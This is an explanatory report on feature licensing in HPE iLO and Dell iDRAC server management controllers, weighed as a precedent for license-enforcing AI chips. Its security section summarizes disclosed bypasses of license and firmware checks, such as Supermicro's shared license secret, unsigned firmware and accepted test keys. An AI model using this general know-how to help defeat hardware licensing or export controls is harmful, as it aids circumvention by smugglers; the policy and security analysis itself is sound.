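# Feature licensing on HPE iLO and Dell iDRAC as a precedent for governing AI hardware

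## Management controllers, feature licenses and hardware governance

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main board that monitors and controls the server, even when the server's operating system is off. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) calls its version Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), and Dell calls its version the Integrated Dell Remote Access Controller (iDRAC). Both companies put the controller in their servers and include its basic functions in the price. Other functions stay locked until the customer buys a license and installs it on the controller. The license is a code or a small file that unlocks functions for which the hardware is already present.

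Server feature licensing is relevant to AI policy because some policy researchers want AI chips to enforce rules on their own use, and one of their proposals is a chip that runs only while its license is valid. Servers with paid, locked functions look like an existing version of that idea. How similar the two are depends heavily on details that are easy to miss when both are called licensing.

### The second computer in the server

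CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes baseboard management controllers (BMCs) as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and firmware and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down". BMCs also routinely measure conditions such as temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*.

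A BMC keeps working when the server's operating system fails because, unlike an ordinary management program, it doesn't depend on that system. HPE gives iLO its own processor and network interface. According to HPE's QuickSpecs specification sheet, the processor in iLO 5 and iLO 6 is an 800 MHz ARM core, and monitoring begins as soon as someone connects a power cord and a network cable. On some models, the controller can instead share one of the server's ordinary network ports, using a separate network address to distinguish its traffic from the server's.

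The *iLO 7 User Guide* (HPE, 2025) describes the controller's powers over the server. iLO reads the temperature sensors and adjusts the fans. It can also cut the power. Its "Force Power Off" command has the same effect as holding down the physical power button for five seconds and works whatever the operating system is doing, though a graceful shutdown needs the operating system's cooperation. After a power failure, the controller starts first. It checks and loads its own firmware, which takes about 30 seconds on most models, and pressing the server's power button during that time only queues a request. It then checks the system ROM, the firmware that starts the server itself, and the server will not boot if the ROM fails the check.

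In a US National Security Agency announcement, the agency's Neal Ziring called the firmware in these controllers "highly privileged" and warned that attackers could use it to control a critical server while bypassing ordinary security tools. The vendor has the same privilege because it writes the firmware. A controller that can cut the power or keep the machine from booting could enforce a license on the whole server. A power cap would be a milder way to do so. HPE offers one and warns that the lowest setting degrades the server's performance.

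Most of the features that HPE and Dell lock behind paid licenses help the administrator, and a server without a paid license still boots and runs its workload. The closest exception in HPE's specification sheet is "Core Boosting", which requires the paid iLO Advanced license and holds more processor cores at higher frequencies on select servers and Intel processors. Without that license, the server still works but runs slightly slower.

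### Reinstalling a server from three hundred miles away

Suppose an HPE ProLiant server in a distant data center no longer starts its operating system. Its administrator logs in to iLO from a browser and reads the hardware log to rule out a failed component. Neither step costs extra. She then points iLO at a disk image, a file on a web server that contains the installer. This "virtual media" appears to the server as a DVD in a USB drive. She sets the server to boot from it at the next reset and restarts the machine with the virtual power button.

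Once the installer loads, an administrator has to choose a disk and set a password. For that she needs the remote console, which shows the server's screen in her browser and passes on her typing. According to HPE's guide, ProLiant servers require a license to use the console after an operating system has started. Without a license, she gets a text view of the server's startup tests. If the installer boots a small operating system of its own, she would lose the display at about the point where she has to enter her choices.

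HPE's documents are less clear about whether she also has to pay for virtual media. According to the specification sheet, an iLO Advanced key activates it, and HPE's trial page lists it beside the console as a main feature of that license. The iLO 7 guide, though, lists only a user privilege and an enabled setting as prerequisites for attaching an image. For the previous generation, ServeTheHome's *HPE iLO 6 Essentials to Advanced Upgrade What Changes in the UI*, a walk-through on a small HPE server, shows the virtual media page behind a license notice before the upgrade and available after it. Dell's licensing is similar. In Dell Technologies' *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2025), the free tier of iDRAC 10 includes neither virtual console nor virtual media.

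An administrator could also restore the operating system without the license. HPE's guide lists network boot among the one-time boot options and doesn't mention a license for it, so if she has prepared an installation script on her network, she may never need to see the screen. Otherwise, she can drive to the server with a USB stick. The license saves her the trip or the preparation, but once the operating system is restored, the server works with or without it.

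### What a feature license is

A feature license is a vendor's permission, checked by the device, to use a function already present in it. Other arrangements with similar names have either the device-checked permission or the built-in function, but not both.

An export license is a government's permission to send goods to a particular buyer or country. Exporters and customs officials check compliance on paper before the goods ship. Nothing in the goods enforces the license, so a chip that reaches the wrong buyer still works normally.

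HPE states that the features unlocked by a purchased iLO license keep working for the life of the server, unlike a software subscription, which ends when the customer stops paying. HPE sells these licenses "with 1yr Support" or "with 3yr Support", but the term applies only to the support contract, which entitles the customer to help and updates. The controllers can also handle licenses that expire, since both vendors issue trial licenses, which last 90 days at HPE and 30 days at Dell.

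When a customer buys a license, the vendor first records the purchase as an entitlement. Dell emails the entitlement to the customer, who exchanges it for license files and installs one on each controller. HPE issues a certificate, and one certificate covers an electronic order of any size. The controller never receives the vendor's record, so it can check only the license key or file.

### How a controller recognizes a genuine license

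The controller is in the customer's building and may have no connection to the vendor. It must determine whether the vendor issued a license by examining the license itself, which is a short string of characters or a small file.

One solution is for the vendor to store the same secret number in every controller it ships. To issue a license, the vendor runs the secret, the name of the function and perhaps the machine's serial number through a formula, and gives the customer the result as a code. The controller runs the same formula with its own copy of the secret and checks that the result matches the code. This takes little computation, and the codes can be short enough to type. But because checking a code and producing one are the same calculation, anyone who extracts the secret from a single controller can issue licenses for all of them. The vendor can't replace the secret in machines already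 in use without new firmware.

A digital signature separates making a license from checking one. The vendor creates a mathematically related pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign each license. Every controller carries the public key, which can check a signature but is of no practical help in making one, so someone who extracts it from a controller still can't forge a license. The remaining attacks are stealing the private key from the vendor and, on the customer's side, copying a genuine license from another machine or altering the controller so that it no longer checks licenses.

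Node-locking stops a copied license from working on another machine. The vendor writes one machine's identity into the license before signing it, and the controller rejects a license that names a different machine. Dell binds its licenses to the service tag, the identifier it gives each server. HPE's terms forbid moving a license between servers, but HPE also sells packs in which one activation key serves many licenses. A key that many servers accept can't be locked to any one of them, so for those packs HPE has to rely on the contract to prevent unlicensed copying.

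An altered controller is a harder problem because the license check is itself firmware, and an owner who can load modified firmware can remove the check. The defense is a root of trust, hardware that verifies firmware before it runs and that ordinary software cannot alter. HPE puts the material for this verification in the iLO chip. When iLO's own firmware fails verification, the system overwrites it with a recovery image if one is available.

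Old firmware can still pass a signature check, because a version from three years ago carries the vendor's genuine signature even if researchers have since found flaws in it. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the oldest version the device may run and refusing anything earlier. However, administrators sometimes have legitimate reasons to go back, usually because an update broke something, and HPE advertises iLO's firmware store partly for that purpose. A vendor that blocks every rollback makes the license check more secure but prevents these customers from undoing a faulty update.

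Finally, the designer has to choose whether a device with a missing or expired license keeps doing its main job (fails open) or stops (fails closed). The iLO and iDRAC tiers fail open, as the administrator's server did. At least one Dell add-on behaves differently. Secure Enterprise Key Manager manages the encryption keys for a server's drives, and Dell says it offers no trial version because the data on the drive would stay locked if the license expired and the customer had no full one in place.

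### Why anyone wants this in an AI chip

The interest comes largely from problems with export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that US controls on AI chips are hard to enforce and to target. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips, kept them in a data center there until inspectors were satisfied, and then sent them to China. Because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, the controls also restrict harmless buyers. The paper proposes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in computing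 hardware that enforce or verify rules about its use. One variety is offline licensing, under which a chip stops or slows down without a valid, limited license. The paper notes that some firms already offer "operating licenses" that allow remote deactivation of certain chip features.

### Four questions inside one claim

The claim that server licensing is a precedent for such chips combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

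1. Can a vendor enforce such a limit?
2. Does the limit resist circumvention?
3. Do customers accept it?
4. Do the answers hold for AI chips?

Enforcement is the easiest to document. Manuals and licensing guides show what the vendor means the controller to do, and hands-on tests show whether it does. ServeTheHome's before-and-after screenshots are good evidence from such a test. Power capping stayed unavailable after the license upgrade because that low-end server model doesn't support it, so a license can only unlock what the hardware has. But the testers were cooperative customers who entered a license and reported what it unlocked, and they didn't try to unlock features without one.

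Evidence of circumvention comes from security researchers who reverse-engineer firmware, vendors' own notices of flaws, and any forged or leaked keys in circulation. One working bypass is enough to prove a weakness, but a lack of published bypasses may mean only that nobody with the skill cared enough about a remote console to try.

Purchases, procurement terms, complaints and switches to rival vendors are evidence of whether customers accept feature licensing. This evidence is easy to misread in either direction. People who comment on licensing are hardly representative of server buyers, and a company that pays may resent the charge or may never have noticed it on the invoice. Accepting a permanent license for an optional console is also a much smaller concession than accepting a license without which the machine stops.

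Server evidence alone can't settle whether any of this holds for AI chips. That also takes comparison with processors whose makers lock functions in the chip itself, and design studies of what an AI-chip license would have to withstand. According to CNAS, designers of commercial mechanisms do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and the firmware verification and rollback protection in Nvidia's data-center chips would probably not stop one. A smuggler has that access, and a stronger motive than the administrator with the dead server, who could drive to the machine instead of defeating the license.

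## Product documents: how HPE and Dell license their controllers

HPE and Dell put mostly the same functions behind a paid license, chiefly the remote screen, virtual media and login through a company directory. HPE customers unlock them by typing in a short license key, and some keys work on hundreds of servers. Dell customers instead load a license file that names one machine. This difference explains most of the other practical differences between the two schemes, including how easily a customer could copy a license.

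### HPE's free level and its paid one

Every ProLiant server comes with iLO Standard, which includes whatever the machine needs to start and run, health monitoring, basic power and cooling control, and the event logs. HPE puts all the features it charges for in a single paid level, iLO Advanced. A customer who orders the physical version of the license can have HPE install it at the factory at no extra cost, and may never handle a key.

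HPE discontinued four license levels with the release of iLO 5 version 1.40: Scale-Out, Essentials, Advanced for BladeSystem and Advanced Premium Security Edition. HPE describes the change as a simplification, under which every function is either standard or part of Advanced. The replacement part number for Essentials is the full Advanced license. However, when ServeTheHome tested a Gen11 MicroServer with the newer iLO 6, the controller's web pages still showed an Essentials license. HPE's current catalog therefore doesn't cover every level that customers see on their machines.

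The newest controller, iLO 7, requires a license for somewhat fewer features than HPE's marketing suggests. HPE still advertises iLO Federation, which discovers and manages many servers together, as a main attraction of the Advanced trial, but it has removed Federation from iLO 7, so a license can't unlock it on those servers. The graphical console still needs a license once an operating system has started.

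Login through a company directory also requires a license. According to HPE's iLO 7 guide, an administrator needs a suitable license to add, edit or delete a directory group, which gives a set of employees access to the controller through their company accounts. Small customers can do without this, since iLO stores up to 12 local accounts for free, but HPE tells customers with more users to connect a directory. According to the guide, remote key managers, separate servers that hold the encryption keys for a machine's drives, also need a license. HPE's store page lists two-factor authentication among the security functions that Advanced unlocks. A customer who doesn't buy a license therefore gives up some protection and convenience, but the server does the same work.

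### Twenty-five characters

HPE's *iLO License service*, a reference page for programmers, shows the license key as five groups of five characters. To install a key by hand, an administrator with permission to change iLO's settings opens the licensing page, types the key and accepts HPE's license agreement. The controller then enables the licensed functions. None of these steps involves contacting HPE over the internet. A script can also send the key to each controller over the local network, so a company could license a few hundred servers in an afternoon.

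The controller holds one license at a time. A new key overwrites the old one, and HPE documents the same command for renewing, upgrading and downgrading. A separate command deletes the license, leaving a license record with mostly empty fields, much like the one in a new controller.

Once a key is installed, iLO displays only its last five digits. This makes it harder for someone with a login to copy a key from one server and use it on another, but a customer who loses the key can't recover it from the screen either. HPE advises customers to write the key down, and those who register it can retrieve it from HPE's licensing portal. *Lost License Key Recovery; Ilo Licensing*, a page from HPE's iLO 5 manual, describes an older method, which is to email HPE a request with proof of purchase.

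An iLO key is too short to contain an ordinary digital signature. Its 25 letters and digits can carry at most about 129 bits of information, while a standard elliptic-curve signature takes 512 bits, or roughly a hundred such characters. The key could instead contain a code that the controller checks against a stored secret, or a shortened signature that is easier to forge. HPE's reference page doesn't name the method, so iLO keys may share the weakness of other stored-secret schemes.

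The key probably doesn't identify a particular server either. For electronic orders, HPE emails the key to the buyer before the buyer chooses which server to use it on, so the key can hardly contain that server's serial number. According to the iLO 5 manual, a key for one type of server won't license another type, but each type covers many machines. HPE's ban on transfers therefore seems to depend mainly on the contract, even for single keys. A customer can delete a key from one controller and enter it into another, and HPE doesn't describe any mechanism in the controller that would detect this.

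A trial license raises a different problem because the controller has to detect when 90 days have passed. According to HPE's guide, iLO gets the date from a time server that the administrator can choose, or from the server's own startup firmware. The customer controls both. Unless iLO also counts elapsed time in some way the customer can't reset, an administrator could in principle extend a trial by setting the clock back. Few administrators would do this for a remote console, and HPE offers the trial on all ProLiant servers anyway, and on its Apollo and Edgeline lines.

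### One master key for a whole company

Large customers can avoid handling individual keys. Under HPE's *Volume Licensing Program (AKA Program) Request Form*, where AKA stands for activation key agreement, HPE assigns a single master key to a company, department or branch. The customer uses that key to activate licenses as needed, paying as it goes, and must buy at least 100 licenses per product over the term of the agreement. It also gives HPE an estimate of how many it will eventually use, which doesn't commit it to buying more than the minimum.

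The arrangement predates HPE's split from HP. Under HP's *Activation Key Agreement*, which ran for one to three years, HP gave the customer one key to deploy throughout its network and charged for each license as the customer used it.

A master key works the same way no matter how many servers use it. The controller checks the key without contacting HPE, so HPE has to learn the number of servers some other way, presumably from the customer's own reports. HPE has in effect chosen convenience over a technical limit on copying for its largest customers. These customers have signed a contract, buy a lot of other equipment from HPE, and would be risking a legal dispute to avoid a fairly small charge. This is a reasonable commercial judgment, but it depends on HPE knowing the customer and being able to sue, and neither would be true of a smuggler hiding behind a shell company.

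HPE's Synergy compute modules, servers that slide into a shared enclosure, come with iLO Advanced, and customers can neither add nor remove a license. The license appears on the controller's licensing page, but it only labels functions that HPE has included in the price. HPE also includes Advanced with Compute Ops Management, its cloud service for managing servers. So when a server reports an Advanced license, the customer may have bought it separately, or HPE may have included it with the hardware or the cloud service.

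### Dell's tiers and what they cost

Dell divides its functions more finely, with four tiers for iDRAC9, the controller in the 14th to 16th generations of PowerEdge servers. According to Dell's May 2025 guide, Basic is the standard tier on smaller rack and tower models and is for customers who "see limited value in management". Express is standard on larger models and an upgrade on the smaller ones. Enterprise adds the virtual console, virtual media and directory login. Datacenter adds finer cooling control and streaming telemetry, a continuous feed of sensor readings that other software can analyze.

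For iDRAC10, in the 17th generation, Dell cut the number of tiers to three and called the free one Core. Some paid functions became free. Boot capture, which records the screen while the server starts, requires the Enterprise tier on iDRAC9 but is included in Core on iDRAC10. Dell now also sells the two paid tiers in a bundle with two add-ons when a customer orders them with a new server. The add-ons are Secure Enterprise Key Manager and Secured Component Verification, which lets the customer check that the delivered server contains the parts the factory installed.

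In May 2025, the list price was $963 for the iDRAC10 Enterprise bundle and $1,193 for the Datacenter bundle. Dell changed its iDRAC prices that August. By March 2026, according to Dell Technologies, customers ordering a license with the server faced considerably higher list prices:

| License bought with the server | May 2025 | March 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iDRAC9 Express (smaller models) | $249 | $423 | 70% |
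| iDRAC9 Enterprise | $489 | $831 | 70% |
| iDRAC9 Datacenter | $689 | $1,171 | 70% |
| iDRAC10 Enterprise bundle | $963 | $1,394 | 45% |
| iDRAC10 Datacenter bundle | $1,193 | $1,785 | 50% |

The iDRAC part of each bundle also went up by 70 percent, so Dell evidently applied the same percentage increase to the whole range. The bundles' total prices rose by a smaller percentage because the separate prices of the add-ons stayed at $249 and $99.

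Dell more than doubled the list price of adding an iDRAC9 Enterprise license after buying the server, from $489 in May 2025 to $1,039 by March 2026. In May 2025, the license had cost the same whether the customer bought it with the server or later. Someone who bought a 16th-generation server in early 2025 and waited another year to upgrade would have paid the extra $550 for a function already in the machine. Only Dell can issue the license, so the owner can't buy a cheaper one from another manufacturer. Large buyers often negotiate discounts, so these list prices are better evidence of how Dell changed its terms than of what customers paid.

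Dell's tiers also affect hardware used for AI. On iDRAC10, only the Datacenter tier provides telemetry from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The same tier is required to monitor the GPUs' separate sensors and to detect leaks in the server's liquid cooling. Datacenter is the default on Dell's XE servers, the line that includes its large GPU machines, so a typical buyer of one of those machines gets the license with the server. On other models, the license determines what the administrator can see of the GPUs, but the GPUs run with or without it.

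### A license file with a machine's name in it

One Dell entitlement covers any number of licenses, but the customer must exchange it for individual licenses, each bound to one server's service tag. Dell License Manager could bind, install and back up licenses for many servers and list each server's license tier, according to its *PowerEdge* support page. Dell retired the standalone version in October 2024 and moved its functions to OpenManage Enterprise, the company's console for managing fleets of servers. Dell's May 2025 guide gives a limit of 1,000 controllers per batch.

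The console can fetch licenses directly if it has an internet connection. Otherwise, someone logs in to Dell's website from another computer, binds the licenses to service tags, downloads the file and imports it into the console. The server itself never has to connect to Dell. Dell's *PowerEdge* article explains how to import a license from a USB drive. The administrator restarts the server, presses F10 to open its built-in setup program, selects the drive and enters the path to the license, which is an ordinary XML file.

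The article, which covers iDRAC7 to iDRAC9, also lists the conditions for importing a license. The file must be intact, and the license must not have expired or already be on the machine. Unlike an iLO controller, the machine can hold several licenses at once. A perpetual license must not carry another server's service tag, and customers can import a "leased" license only after the lease has begun. So Dell designed its format for licenses that start and stop on set dates, even though its *PowerEdge* support page for iDRAC9 describes the ordinary license as perpetual and valid for the life of the server.

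Dell also ties each license to a server generation. Importing a license bought for a different generation produces an error, and the customer has to buy new licenses when it replaces its servers. HPE's customers can't transfer their licenses to replacement servers either, since the licenses stay with the old machines, but HPE sells the same Advanced license for every generation of iLO. A customer may therefore be able to use a spare HPE key on a newer generation of server, which Dell's licenses don't allow.

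Dell's trial licenses for iDRAC Enterprise and Datacenter last 30 days, and a customer can import a trial only once per product. To enforce this limit, the controller has to keep a record of the first trial after it ends, somewhere the owner can't easily erase it. Any scheme of expiring licenses needs such a record, because otherwise the customer could load the same license again and again. In 2020, when many companies were limiting travel, Dell also offered a free 240-day trial of iDRAC Enterprise so that administrators could work from home.

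Binding a license to one server causes trouble when a technician replaces the main board, because that also removes the controller and any license stored on it. Dell's *iDRAC7 virksomhet lisens nytte for bruk etter hovedkort utskifting*, a support page with a Norwegian title about this repair on an older controller, offers a small program that installs a temporary 30-day license. The program works once per server. Dell makes customers responsible for backing up and restoring the permanent license. For iDRAC9, customers can download a lost license again from Dell's website because Dell keeps a record of who bought what.

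### The two schemes compared

The table sets a purchased iLO Advanced license beside a purchased iDRAC license, with the trial versions where they differ.

| | HPE iLO Advanced | Dell iDRAC paid tiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | A key works on a type of server; HPE's terms require one license per server | A file names one service tag and works on one server generation |
| Copying | Volume keys work on many servers by design | A copy of a perpetual license fails on a server with another service tag |
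| Expiry | None; the trial lasts 90 days | None; the trial lasts 30 days and works once per product |
| Revocation | The owner can delete the key; HPE documents no remote cancellation | Dell documents no remote cancellation |
| Transfer | HPE's terms forbid it | The service-tag check blocks it |
| Need for a connection | None; an administrator can type the key in | None for the server; the customer gets the file through Dell's website |

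Dell's scheme is stricter about copying. Dell binds each license to a service tag when the customer exchanges an entitlement, so it knows which server each license went to. A customer with 50 licenses can't use them on 60 servers without defeating the check itself. HPE's scheme lacks this control but is simpler for the customer, who needs only a string of characters.

Revocation is of little use to HPE or Dell because they sell perpetual licenses to controllers that may never go online, and an offline controller can't receive notice that its license has been canceled. If an HPE master key leaked, HPE could stop issuing licenses under it and pursue the customer, but servers that already had the key would keep the licensed features. HPE might block the key in a later version of iLO's firmware, but that would work only on controllers whose owners installed the update. When the licensed feature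 is a remote console, the vendor loses one sale per server. A government that wanted to withdraw a license from a smuggled AI chip would need another method, and the obvious one is to issue short-term licenses and refuse to renew them. HPE and Dell use short-term licenses only for trials and a few newer products.

### What happens without a license

Neither vendor charges for the controller's most drastic function, turning a server off and on remotely. HPE includes the virtual power button among iLO's standard functions, which need no paid license. Dell lists power control and boot control in iDRAC9's Basic tier. Its iDRAC10 guide is less explicit. The table of functions has no line for switching a server on or off, and it puts "Power/Thermal Control" in the paid tiers. That label probably refers to functions such as capping a server's power consumption, which also require a paid license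 on iDRAC9, but the iDRAC9 documents are better evidence that Dell doesn't charge for switching a server on or off.

A new server normally has no paid license. HPE ships iLO with an empty license record, and Dell's price list shows Core as "FREE". When a trial ends, the server returns to having no paid license and keeps computing.

Losing a license could cause more trouble on older equipment. The temporary license for iDRAC7 is meant to let customers activate the controller's dedicated network port after a repair, and Dell describes it as a workaround for "lights-out" data centers, where nobody is normally on site. If that port was the only route to the controller, an administrator without a license would have had to send someone to the building, though the server would have kept running. Dell has since included the dedicated port in iDRAC9's free tier.

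Dell's Secure Enterprise Key Manager is the exception. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything written to it and, after losing power, stays locked until it receives the right key. With this add-on, the controller can manage the server's keys locally or get them from a separate key server, which can handle thousands of drives from one place. The license costs $249 on its own and requires a paid iDRAC tier. In May 2025, Dell warned that if the license expired and the server had no full license, the data on the drive "will be locked". In the March 2026 guide, the wording is "will become inaccessible".

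The processors in such a server would still run, but a database server is useless if it can't read its database. In the terms used for AI chips, this license fails closed. Dell can switch off the remote console without affecting the server's work because no program on the server needs it. But every program that uses an encrypted drive needs the key, and so depends on the license for the function that supplies the key. Programs on an AI chip would likewise depend, by design, on a license for the chip's ability to compute.

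Dell offers no trial of the key manager because an expired license could leave data locked. A trial is the license most likely to expire unnoticed, because the person who installed it may have been experimenting and may have moved on. Dell's warning doesn't say that the data is lost permanently, and a full license would presumably restore access. But a hospital or bank could suffer serious harm in the hours before anyone worked out why its drives were locked.

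In 2026, Dell introduced something closer to a recurring license, a one- or three-year subscription called OpenManage Enterprise Integrated Rack. It is sold only for Dell's integrated racks, in which servers share power and liquid cooling. The customer loads a license on each server's iDRAC, and the management console enforces it for the whole rack. Every server needs an active subscription, so one lapsed license makes the rack unlicensed. When the subscription expires, everything it enabled stops working. The console still detects coolant leaks, since detection is free, but shutting off the pumps in response requires a license, as does shutting down the servers and cooling units in a safe sequence.

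This expiring license covers large, expensive computing equipment, and a lapse is risky because a coolant leak that nobody stops could damage the whole rack. The servers still keep computing after it lapses. To help prevent a lapse, the console warns the customer three months ahead, one month ahead and on the day, and Dell's sales staff may grant a free extension on request. The temporary license after a board repair and the long trial in 2020 are other cases where Dell relaxed its licensing to avoid stranding good customers. An authority that licensed AI chips would face similar requests from honest users with dead boards and late paperwork. It would have to grant some of them without also granting requests from smugglers who tell the same story.

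### Licenses sold, copied and left unused

Price lists and manuals contain no sales figures. HPE's volume program requires at least 100 licenses, but we can't infer from that how many companies have joined or how many servers each has licensed. Dell must hold better numbers, since it binds each license to a service tag, but its licensing guides don't include them. Even a sales total would be hard to interpret, because it would probably combine buyers of Synergy modules and XE servers, who received the license automatically, with customers who compared the tiers and decided the console was worth the money.

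Such documents contain even less evidence of copying. HPE's terms forbid transfers, but ServeTheHome ran its test with an Advanced key it had bought on eBay. That purchase shows that keys are sold outside HPE's own sales channels, although the seller may have had a new, unused license. The manuals and the purchase don't show how many servers run on keys that the servers' owners never paid for, and HPE itself may not know when a master key is used.

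Unused licenses are just as hard to count. A company may pay for an Enterprise license on every server because its standard order includes one, then manage them all with other tools. Dell's inventory software reports each controller's license tier, but the tier doesn't show whether anyone has opened the console in the past year.

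## Security research: how license checks and controller firmware have failed

Someone can get a paid function without paying by reusing a genuine license on a second machine, forging a license that the controller accepts, or replacing the firmware that checks licenses. Stopping each method requires a different safeguard, and a vendor that neglects one gets little benefit from the others. Most of the public evidence about forged licenses and altered firmware concerns Supermicro, a competitor of HPE and Dell that also charges for some functions of its management controllers.

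### A genuine license on too many machines

Reusing a license takes no technical skill if nothing limits how many machines accept it, as with HPE's volume keys. The usual remedy is node-locking, which ties each license to a particular machine, as Dell's license files do. A vendor could also run an online service that counts activations, but every controller would then have to connect to it, and many data centers keep their controllers off the internet.

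Supermicro uses node-locking, which ties each license key to one motherboard. According to its *OOB Key Activation Guide*, the key matches the MAC address (a network address assigned by the manufacturer) of the board's controller and lasts as long as the board does. The lock fails if the owner can give a second board the same address, so a number burned permanently into a chip is a safer identifier than one kept in rewritable memory.

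If a vendor doesn't lock a license key to one machine, the key has to stay private. *Lights Out* (2026), a survey of controller security by HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, reports a chain of flaws in the older iLO 4 that let people without a login read a factory record. The record holds the default administrator password and has a field for a license key. Moore was looking for the password and doesn't list a license key among the items he recovered. But a key stolen this way would be genuine, and another server of the right type would probably accept it.

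### One secret in five years of Supermicro boards

Supermicro began offering remote updates of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, through the controllers on its X9 boards. When a customer asked whether this required a license, Supermicro replied that the feature was for updating many servers at once and that the customer could still update a board by starting it from a virtual USB stick. Supermicro still charged for remote updates on later boards. According to *Supermicro BMC License*, a page from the open-source firmware update project fwupd, X11 and H12 boards and some X10 boards need a paid license to apply BIOS or controller updates through the standard Redfish management interface.

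In May 2018, Peter Kleissner reported on his website that the licenses for boards sold from 2013 to 2018 relied on one shared secret, which he had recovered in a night.

The scheme failed on every board at once because every board held the secret needed to issue a license. Node-locking doesn't help, since anyone with the secret can make a license for any machine. Even a difficult attack is enough to break the scheme, because only one person has to carry it out and everyone else can use the result.

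Such a scheme is awkward to repair. The vendor could put a new secret in new firmware, but paying customers would still hold keys made with the old one, so the vendor would have to reissue those keys or keep accepting them. Owners with forged licenses would have no reason to install the update. In this case, the paid function was also a convenient way to install updates, so customers without a license had to do more work to install a repair.

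A vendor that prefers stored secrets can at least give each machine a different one. Moore compared how controllers protect saved passwords. Supermicro builds one encryption key into the firmware of a whole family of controllers, so extracting it once exposes the saved passwords on all of them. Lenovo keeps a different key in a security chip on each board, so extracting one key exposes only that board's passwords. If Supermicro had protected its license secret the way Lenovo protects its password keys, Kleissner's night of work would have unlocked only one server. A vendor that does this has to record a secret for every board it makes and guard the list.

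A digital signature avoids the list, and Supermicro's newer licenses appear to have one. The current activation guide shows a license file whose "Signature" field contains 2,048 bits, which is enough for a digital signature. The sample file is dated April 2020, so Supermicro had probably adopted the format by about then. The older web interface still takes a 24-character key, the only kind that Supermicro described in an earlier version of the instructions. Like HPE's key, it is too short to hold an ordinary signature.

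The label alone doesn't prove that Supermicro's controllers check the signature properly. The new format also doesn't protect boards that still accept the short key.

### Loading firmware without the check

Even a perfect license format fails if the owner can install firmware that doesn't check licenses. In 2018, the firmware security company Eclypsium reported in *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems* that Supermicro's controllers accepted and stored new firmware without verifying any signature on it. An owner with the skill to modify the firmware could have removed the license check without knowing the shared secret.

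Supermicro told Eclypsium that all its new products would have the missing safeguard, signed firmware, but owners of existing X10 and X11 systems had to ask for it. *Supermicro Responds to Bleeping Computer Regarding Security Concerns* (2018), a Supermicro statement republished by the reseller Boston, told customers with existing platforms to ask their sales representative whether signing and rollback limits were appropriate for them. They would also need a new BIOS, which Supermicro would make available "based on demand". Signing on request might suit a customer worried about intruders, but an owner who wants to evade a license won't ask for it.

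Dell had a different gap in the same year. Jon Sands and Adam Nielsen wanted finer control over the fans in their 12th-generation PowerEdge servers, and ended up with complete control of the iDRAC. In an interview for ServeTheHome's *iDRACula Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Legacy Dell EMC Servers* (2018), Sands said they could install their own software on the controller and that it could survive a later installation of genuine Dell firmware. Dell said the remote version of the attack relied on returning the controller to older firmware with a known flaw. Rollback protection would have blocked that route. Sands and Nielsen had a second route that needed physical access to the server but no login.

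The flaw affected Dell's 12th- and 13th-generation servers. Sands said a Dell engineer had told him that such attacks were impossible from the 14th generation onward because those servers have a hardware root of trust, which the processors in the older controllers couldn't support. "Impossible" is a strong claim for any security feature. Dell could promise a patch for the older servers, but it couldn't add that hardware to machines it had already sold.

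Sands and Nielsen owned the servers, had spare time and were annoyed by a restriction. Neither was a thief or a professional researcher. Someone in the same position might also try to defeat a license check.

### A signing key marked "do not trust"

Engineers sign many trial versions of firmware during development, often with a test key that they guard less closely. The finished product is supposed to reject that key. In 2024, the security company Binarly found a test key that Supermicro's firmware still accepted. The key was labeled as a test key in its certificate, along with the words "DO NOT TRUST", according to Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation*. Binarly confirmed that the key was in the latest firmware for one board, the R12SPD-R, and found it in the firmware of 25 other board series, more than half of them from the X13 generation.

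Anyone with the private half of this key could sign altered firmware that the boards would accept as genuine. Binarly hadn't seen the private half in public, and the label doesn't prove that Supermicro had lost control of it. Supermicro declined the report in July 2024. Binarly didn't have the hardware, so it couldn't confirm which keys the chips store permanently. However, the startup code for a few boards was signed with the test key, which suggests that some chips trust it. If so, a firmware update may not fix the problem, because nobody can rewrite the memory that holds the chip's permanent keys.

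The remedy is mostly discipline in handling keys. The vendor keeps a separate production key in well-guarded hardware, checks before release that the product accepts no other, and plans a way to retire a key that leaks. Companies seem to find this difficult. In July 2024, Supermicro announced in its *Security Center* a fix for BIOS firmware that relied on sample keys, which the firmware supplier American Megatrends International had provided only as a reference example. In Dell's iDRAC10, Moore found a fallback encryption key that developers had marked for removal before release.

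### Three attempts at one repair

Supermicro lists signed firmware, rollback protection and a hardware root of trust among the features of its X12 to X14 generations. Researchers at Binarly still got altered firmware past the signature check on some of these boards. *Have you patched?* (Anton Ivanov, 2026) describes the fault and the year it took to fix. In general terms, the controller relied on the uploaded file to specify which parts to verify. Although the cryptography was sound, a modified file could therefore pass the check with a genuine signature and still install altered firmware.

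Supermicro disclosed the original flaw in January 2025 and issued a fix. Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and both findings became public that September. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Binarly got around those fixes too, and Supermicro released another set of fixes in January 2026. According to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the latest flaws affected selected X11 to X14 boards and AMD-based H12 to H14 boards, and every affected board needs new controller firmware.

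Ivanov examined two of the updated boards and concluded, with some reservations, that the problem was finally fixed. Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, so the flawed older versions still carry valid signatures, and only a separate check of the file's layout blocks them. On the X13 board, Supermicro had also put the new checks in the controller's ordinary software, whereas the old ones ran in a protected area. Someone with full control of that software might be able to switch them off. Gaining that control would be hard for an intruder but much easier for the server's owner.

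Before the final fix, Binarly's altered software ran on that X13 board whether or not the hardware root of trust was enabled. A root of trust verifies only what its designers built it to verify, so it can't make up for a gap they leave in the chain of trust.

### Recent flaws in iLO and iDRAC

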